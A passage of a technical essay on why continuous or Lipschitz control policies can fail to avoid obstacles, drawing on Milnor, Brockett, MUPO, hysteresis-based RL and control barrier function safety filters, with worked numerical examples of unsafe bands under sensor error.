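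A theorem by the mathematician John Milnor generalizes this to any smooth policy that brings a system to a stable target. One can always stretch the set of all states from which the policy reaches the target smoothly into the whole plane, or the whole space in higher dimensions, so this set never has a hole. A plane with an obstacle cut out has a hole, so no smooth policy can bring the dog to the cat from every position. The theorem also applies to the pendulum, because its angles form a circle. No smooth policy can swing it up from every state, but when a policy fails, the pendulum only stays down.

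Limits on how a machine can move can have the same effect as an obstacle. Sontag's example is a shopping cart, which can roll and turn but cannot slide sideways. By Brockett's theorem, a policy that is continuous at the target can stabilize a system only if the system can produce small velocities in every direction near the target. The cart can't, so no such policy can park it at an exact position and angle, even with no obstacles around. A policy that also depends on time can sometimes avoid this limit. Sontag cites a general result of this kind by Coron for systems that, like the cart, stay put without a command.

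Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proved two theorems for tasks with a deadline. The first shows that no policy can meet all of these conditions at once:

- The policy and the dynamics are both Lipschitz.
- From every starting state, the system avoids the obstacle and reaches the goal region by the deadline.
- Any closed loop of states in the goal region can shrink to a point without touching the obstacle.
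- The starting region contains a loop that cannot shrink in this way, such as a ring around the obstacle.

To see why, suppose a vehicle is released from every point of the ring at the same moment. Under a Lipschitz policy, vehicles that start close together stay connected, so they form a closed loop at every later time. At the deadline the whole loop lies in the goal region, where it can shrink to a point. The original ring could therefore shrink to a point without crossing the obstacle, which is impossible.

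On a road, the starting positions usually don't surround the obstacle, so this theorem doesn't apply, but Zou and colleagues' other theorem does. It states that no continuous policy can reproduce the best plan if that plan passes left from some starting positions and right from others. A continuous policy can still be safe if it always passes on the same side, but some vehicles then take a longer route. They acknowledge this, although they write elsewhere that continuous policies inevitably violate the constraints. On a road, that is true only of policies that send some vehicles left and others right.

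A vehicle that can stop has another way out. It can wait in front of the obstacle, which is safe but misses the deadline.

### Crashes from the middle of the road

Zou and colleagues tested these ideas on two simulated driving tasks. In one, a car must go around a stationary obstacle and return to its path. In the other, a second vehicle approaches from the left at constant speed, and the car must either accelerate and pass in front of it or brake and let it go first.

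Zou and colleagues compared two standard algorithms that train continuous policies, SAC and DSAC, with their own method, multimodal policy optimization (MUPO), which can switch abruptly. During training, DSAC and MUPO earned similar returns, and both seemed to satisfy the safety constraints. The difference appeared only when the car started 1 cm left of the centre, exactly at the centre or 1 cm right of it. MUPO steered clearly to one side or the other, while the continuous policy blended the two manoeuvres and violated the constraint. Random starting positions rarely fall into such a narrow strip, so ordinary tests are likely to miss the failure.

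They also ran both kinds of policy on a mobile robot that drove at 0.3 m/s towards a square obstacle. With the continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when starting from the sides but hit it when starting from the centre. With MUPO, it avoided the obstacle from every starting position they tried. These tests show that the failure can happen on real hardware, but they did not measure how often it does.

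### How wide the unsafe band is

A Lipschitz bound L sets a minimum width for the band of positions where a policy steers too little to avoid an obstacle. Suppose the vehicle is at the last point where it can still clear the obstacle, which takes at least 0.1 rad of steering to one side. A policy that passes the obstacle on either side, depending on position, commands at least 0.1 rad at one position and at most −0.1 rad at another. Because these commands differ by at least 0.2 rad, the positions must be at least 0.2/L apart, and between them lies a band at least that wide where the command is too small to clear the obstacle on either side. Even with perfect sensors, the band is at least 2 cm wide at L = 10 rad/m and at least 20 cm wide at L = 1 rad/m.

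The band is narrower farther back, because a vehicle slightly to the left steers slightly left, which moves it farther from the centre and makes the next command stronger. If the steering angle sets the direction of travel and the policy is as steep as its bound allows, then for small angles the distance from the centre grows by a factor of e^(L × d) over d metres of driving. Half a metre before the last point, the band is 0.13 mm wide instead of 2 cm at L = 10, and 12 cm instead of 20 cm at L = 1. This may be why the failures that Zou and colleagues found needed such precise starting positions.

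Braking for a stationary obstacle is easier because it has only one safe direction. Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s and can slow down by at most 5 m/s every second. If it brakes fully at once, it needs 10 m to stop. A policy with a finite L has to build up the braking gradually as the distance shrinks, so it must begin earlier. With L in m/s² per metre, the extra distance is 5/(2L):

| L | Length of the ramp | Distance at which braking must begin |
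|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 m | 10 m |
| 5 | 1 m | 10.5 m |
| 0.5 | 10 m | 15 m |

If the sensor can overestimate the distance to an obstacle by up to ε, the car has to start braking a distance ε earlier. This creates no unsafe band, because braking early is safe as long as nobody is following too closely. Braking earlier does lose time, and it requires the sensor to detect the obstacle from farther away. But when another vehicle crosses the road, the car has to choose between accelerating and braking, and doing something in between can cause a collision. So this choice has an unsafe band, as steering does.

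### When sensor errors meet a switching line

With perfect sensors, a policy that switches abruptly from steering left to steering right has no unsafe band. Sontag explains how measurement errors change this. If the system is slightly to the left of the switching line but the sensor places it on the right, the policy steers right, towards the line instead of away from it. If the errors keep placing it on the wrong side, the commands alternate and the system stays near the line, which control engineers call chattering.

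Chattering can drive a vehicle straight into an obstacle. In *Hysteresis-Based RL*, de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022) used DQN to train a policy for a simple vehicle that moves forward at a constant speed and chooses between five sideways speeds. They added noise of magnitude 0.1 to its sideways position. Vehicles that started 0.15 to either side of the centre passed the obstacle, but one that started at the centre crashed into it. In another task, a PPO policy had to move a point around a circle to a target. When the point started directly opposite the target, the same amount of noise kept it near its starting position for the full 4-second simulation.

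A smoother policy does not solve this problem. If the vehicle is within ε of the centre, an error of at most ε can make it appear to be at the centre, where a continuous policy steers straight ahead. Worst-case errors can continue to do this until the vehicle reaches the obstacle. The unsafe band is therefore at least 2ε wide, however early the vehicle starts to steer. The table continues the earlier example, in which clearing the obstacle takes 0.1 rad.

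| Policy | Band at the last point, exact sensor | Band 0.5 m earlier, exact sensor | Band 0.5 m earlier, errors up to 1 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 rad/m | 20 cm | 12 cm | 14 cm |
| L = 10 rad/m | 2 cm | 0.13 mm | 2.01 cm |
| Jump at the centre | None | None | 2 cm |

With observation errors of up to 1 cm, making the policy steeper than 10 rad/m has almost no benefit, because at that slope a 1 cm error can already change the steering by the full 0.1 rad that clears the obstacle.

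The policies in the table are memoryless, meaning they choose each action from the current observation alone. Sontag cites a theorem about such policies for systems where the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as it does in many robots. If some memoryless policy stabilizes the system despite small sensor errors, however often it makes decisions, then there is also one that is smooth everywhere except possibly at the target. So if no smooth policy of this kind can do the task, no memoryless policy can tolerate even small errors at arbitrarily high decision rates. The theorem concerns only systems without physical obstacles, but the vehicle fails for a similar reason.

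A controller can tolerate larger measurement errors if it decides less often. Sontag suggests keeping the chosen direction for a minimum time, even if it may be wrong, until the system is far enough from the line for the next measurement to be unambiguous. For the vehicle, this means moving sideways by more than 2ε. At a sideways speed of 0.2 m/s and with errors of up to 1 cm, it has to keep its direction for just over 0.1 seconds. A controller that makes 250 decisions per second would have to keep the same direction for more than 25 decisions. Sontag also gives a general theorem in which the tolerable error is proportional to the shortest time between decisions. However, the system can become unstable if the intervals are very long.

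### Giving the policy a memory

Hysteresis also prevents the policy from switching back too soon, but it uses a gap between two thresholds instead of a waiting time. A household thermostat, for example, switches the heating on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C, so small errors around 20 °C have no effect.

De Priester and colleagues build hysteresis into a learned controller in several steps:

1. Train an ordinary policy and find the critical points, where trajectories that start close together go in opposite directions.
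2. Divide the state space at those points, and extend each half across the dividing line by simulating the system backwards in time. The two regions now overlap.
3. Train one policy on each region, starting from the original policy. Neither has to learn a jump.
4. Store which policy is active, and switch to the other only when the measured state leaves the active policy's region.

In the overlap, the same observation can lead to either action, depending on which policy was already active. With this controller, the vehicle avoided the obstacle from all five starting positions in the test, under the same noise that made it crash with the DQN policy. The point on the circle also reached its target.

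They state that the overlap must be wider than the magnitude of the noise. In the obstacle task, the overlap was at least 0.11 wide and the noise had a magnitude of 0.1. But if errors can reach 0.1 in either direction, a width of 0.11 is not enough for a worst-case guarantee. Suppose the overlap extends 0.055 to each side of the centre. A vehicle at the centre could measure its position as −0.06, which activates one policy, and then as 0.06, which activates the other. To rule out this switching back and forth, the overlap must be at least 2ε wide, where ε is the largest error, or 0.2 here. Each policy steers away from the line, so with that width the vehicle can change policies at most once. The actual overlap may have been wider than 0.11, and the noise in the test was probably not the worst possible.

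If a controller switches between two policies that each have a Lipschitz constant of at most L, a sensor error of size ε changes the action by at most Lε as long as the same policy stays active. The controller as a whole has no such bound, because an error near the boundary between their regions can trigger the switch.

### Outputs with two modes

MUPO switches between actions without using memory. Its network outputs two normal distributions and a probability for each, and the policy uses the mean of the more probable one as its action. One mean can correspond to passing on the left and the other to passing on the right, so the steering jumps when the other distribution becomes more probable.

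Zou and colleagues apply spectral normalization with a target of L = 1 so that neither mean approximates the jump with a steep slope. If the bound holds exactly, a sensor error moves each mean by at most Lε. The command then always stays within Lε of one of the two intended manoeuvres and is never a compromise between them. Where the probabilities are far enough apart to pass the margin test, the choice of manoeuvre is also certain.

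Near the switching line, however, errors can make MUPO alternate between left and right. Zou and colleagues' tests don't address this because they varied the starting position, not the sensor error. The policy could avoid alternating by remembering its current manoeuvre and keeping it until the other one's probability leads by a set amount. If an error can change each probability by at most Lε, requiring a lead of more than 2Lε, as in the margin test, prevents errors alone from causing repeated switches.

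A state-dependent bound, which LipsNet is designed to provide but does not certify, lets the policy be steep near the switching line and gentle elsewhere. With perfect sensors, raising the local bound to 100 rad/m at the line reduces the minimum width of the band from 20 cm to 2 mm, and the policy can keep L = 1 on the rest of the road. But the certificate is then weak near the line, where a 1 cm error can change the steering by up to 1 rad, and the 2ε minimum still applies.

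### Wider margins

A larger safety margin is like braking earlier. *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (Berkane, 2020) describes a rule for a robot that can move in any direction. As the robot approaches an obstacle, the rule gradually removes the part of the robot's velocity that points towards the obstacle. In the simulation, the removal starts at a distance of 0.4 and is complete at 0.2.

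If the robot drives straight at a wall at speed 1, the speed command falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of 0.2, a slope of 5. Starting to slow down 0.6 from the wall would halve the slope, but the simulated sensor only reaches 0.5, which sets a lower limit on L. If the measured distance can be wrong by up to ε, the robot stops approaching at least 0.2 − ε from the wall, so it remains safe if ε is below 0.2.

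The robot cannot crash, but it can get stuck. Berkane proves that for round obstacles and a rule that switches at the boundary, each obstacle has one unwanted resting point behind it, directly opposite the target. The smoothed rule has the same weakness. The resting point is unstable, so with accurate measurements the robot reaches its target from almost every starting position. Persistent sensor errors could hold it near that point, as they hold the vehicle at the centre of the road. Berkane says a hybrid controller, which combines continuous motion with switching between modes, can remove these resting points.

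### How steep a safety filter can be

A safety filter checks a policy's proposed action and changes it as little as possible to keep the system safe. Most filters use a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly the filter allows it to fall.

For a robot that approaches a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. The filter might limit the robot's speed towards the wall to 5h per second, so a robot commanded to drive at 1 m/s starts to slow down 0.2 m from the wall. The filter's Lipschitz constant with respect to distance is 5 per second. If engineers lower it to 1 per second, the robot starts to slow down at 1 m. To allow for sensor errors, they can subtract ε from the measured distance before applying the speed limit.

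In other systems, the filter itself can jump. The size of its correction is

(shortfall in the safety condition) / (influence of the action on h).

If the influence approaches zero, the correction can change abruptly or grow without limit. *Continuity and Boundedness of Minimum-Norm CBF-Safe Controllers* (Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortés, 2023) shows both cases with an object whose position p and velocity v must satisfy p² + v² ≤ 1. At p = 1 and v = 0, the object is at rest at the edge of the safe set, and the filter applies no force. If the object is at the edge and moving outwards at a speed of 0.01, the filter applies a braking force of almost 1. A velocity error of 0.01 can therefore change the force by almost 1, and the ratio of force change to velocity error grows without limit as the speed approaches zero.

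In the second case, the actuator becomes weaker as the object slows down, in proportion to v², so the command must be about 100 at a speed of 0.1 and about 10,000 at 0.01. Alyaseen and colleagues prove that where such jumps occur on the edge of the safe set depends only on the set's shape, so choosing another barrier function for the same set doesn't help. No bounded controller can satisfy the safety condition if the smallest correction is unbounded, but a continuous safe controller may still exist if the correction jumps but stays bounded.

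A filter that has to respect several obstacles can become steep even when each constraint is harmless alone. Wu, Liu and Jiang (2024), in *Constructive Safety Control*, consider an agent that wants to move at speed 1 through the gap between two discs. The discs have radius D, and their centres are 2 apart. Along the centre line, the filter's Lipschitz constant is at least D/(1 − D):

| Radius D | Width of the gap | Lower bound on the filter's L |
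|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 99 |
| 1 | 0 | Not Lipschitz |

At D = 0.99, the filter slows the agent to 0.14 as it approaches, then causes the steep slope by letting it return to full speed just before the narrowest point.

The proposed solution, feasible-set reshaping, replaces the safety constraints with limits in a fixed set of directions. These limits are stricter than the original constraints, so the agent stays safe, and they guarantee that the filter is Lipschitz. They also slow the agent. With five directions and D = 0.99, the formulas allow a speed of only 0.003 to 0.03 in the middle of the gap, depending on one setting, whereas the original filter allows 1.

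Other guarantees about filters are weaker than a bound on L. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) notes that a strict barrier function makes the filter locally Lipschitz. This gives a finite constant near each state, but a certificate needs the constant's value. *Safety-Critical Control of Discontinuous Systems with Nonsmooth Safe Sets* (Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortes, 2024) presents a filter for complicated safe sets that is continuous wherever the dynamics are, but continuity alone does not limit the slope. The filter in *Safety-Critical Control with Guaranteed Lipschitz Continuity via Filtered Control Barrier Functions* (2025) is Lipschitz in time, so it limits how much the command can change per second. A sensor error that lasts long enough can still change the command by a large amount.

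### What each remedy can certify

The table assumes that the policies involved have a certified constant L and that sensor errors never exceed ε.

| Remedy | What engineers can prove | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Always pass on one side | The action changes by at most Lε, and there is no forced unsafe band | Longer routes for some starting positions |
| Hysteresis with an overlap of at least 2ε | At most one switch for the simple vehicle, and a change of at most Lε between switches | A memory, and extra room before the obstacle |
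| Mixture output | The action stays within Lε of one of the intended manoeuvres | The manoeuvres can alternate near the line |
| State-dependent bound | The action changes by at most the local constant times ε | The unsafe band becomes narrower but remains |
| Wider margin | The robot keeps its distance to within ε | Earlier reactions, and the robot can get stuck |
| Safety filter | The system stays safe if the filter allows for the error | The filter's own L can be large or infinite |

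Hysteresis is the only one of these that lets the vehicle use both sides of the road while limiting how sensor errors affect its choice of side. For example, suppose there are two policies with L = 1 rad/m, one for each side, that always steer at least 0.1 rad in their own direction. With an overlap of 2 cm, sensor errors of up to 1 cm change the steering by at most 0.01 rad between switches. In the worst case, the vehicle starts 2 cm on the wrong side and steers back to the centre before it changes policies. This can take up to 20 cm of driving, so the vehicle has to begin the manoeuvre at least that much earlier. But hysteresis removes the 14 cm unsafe band of the single policy with the same L.
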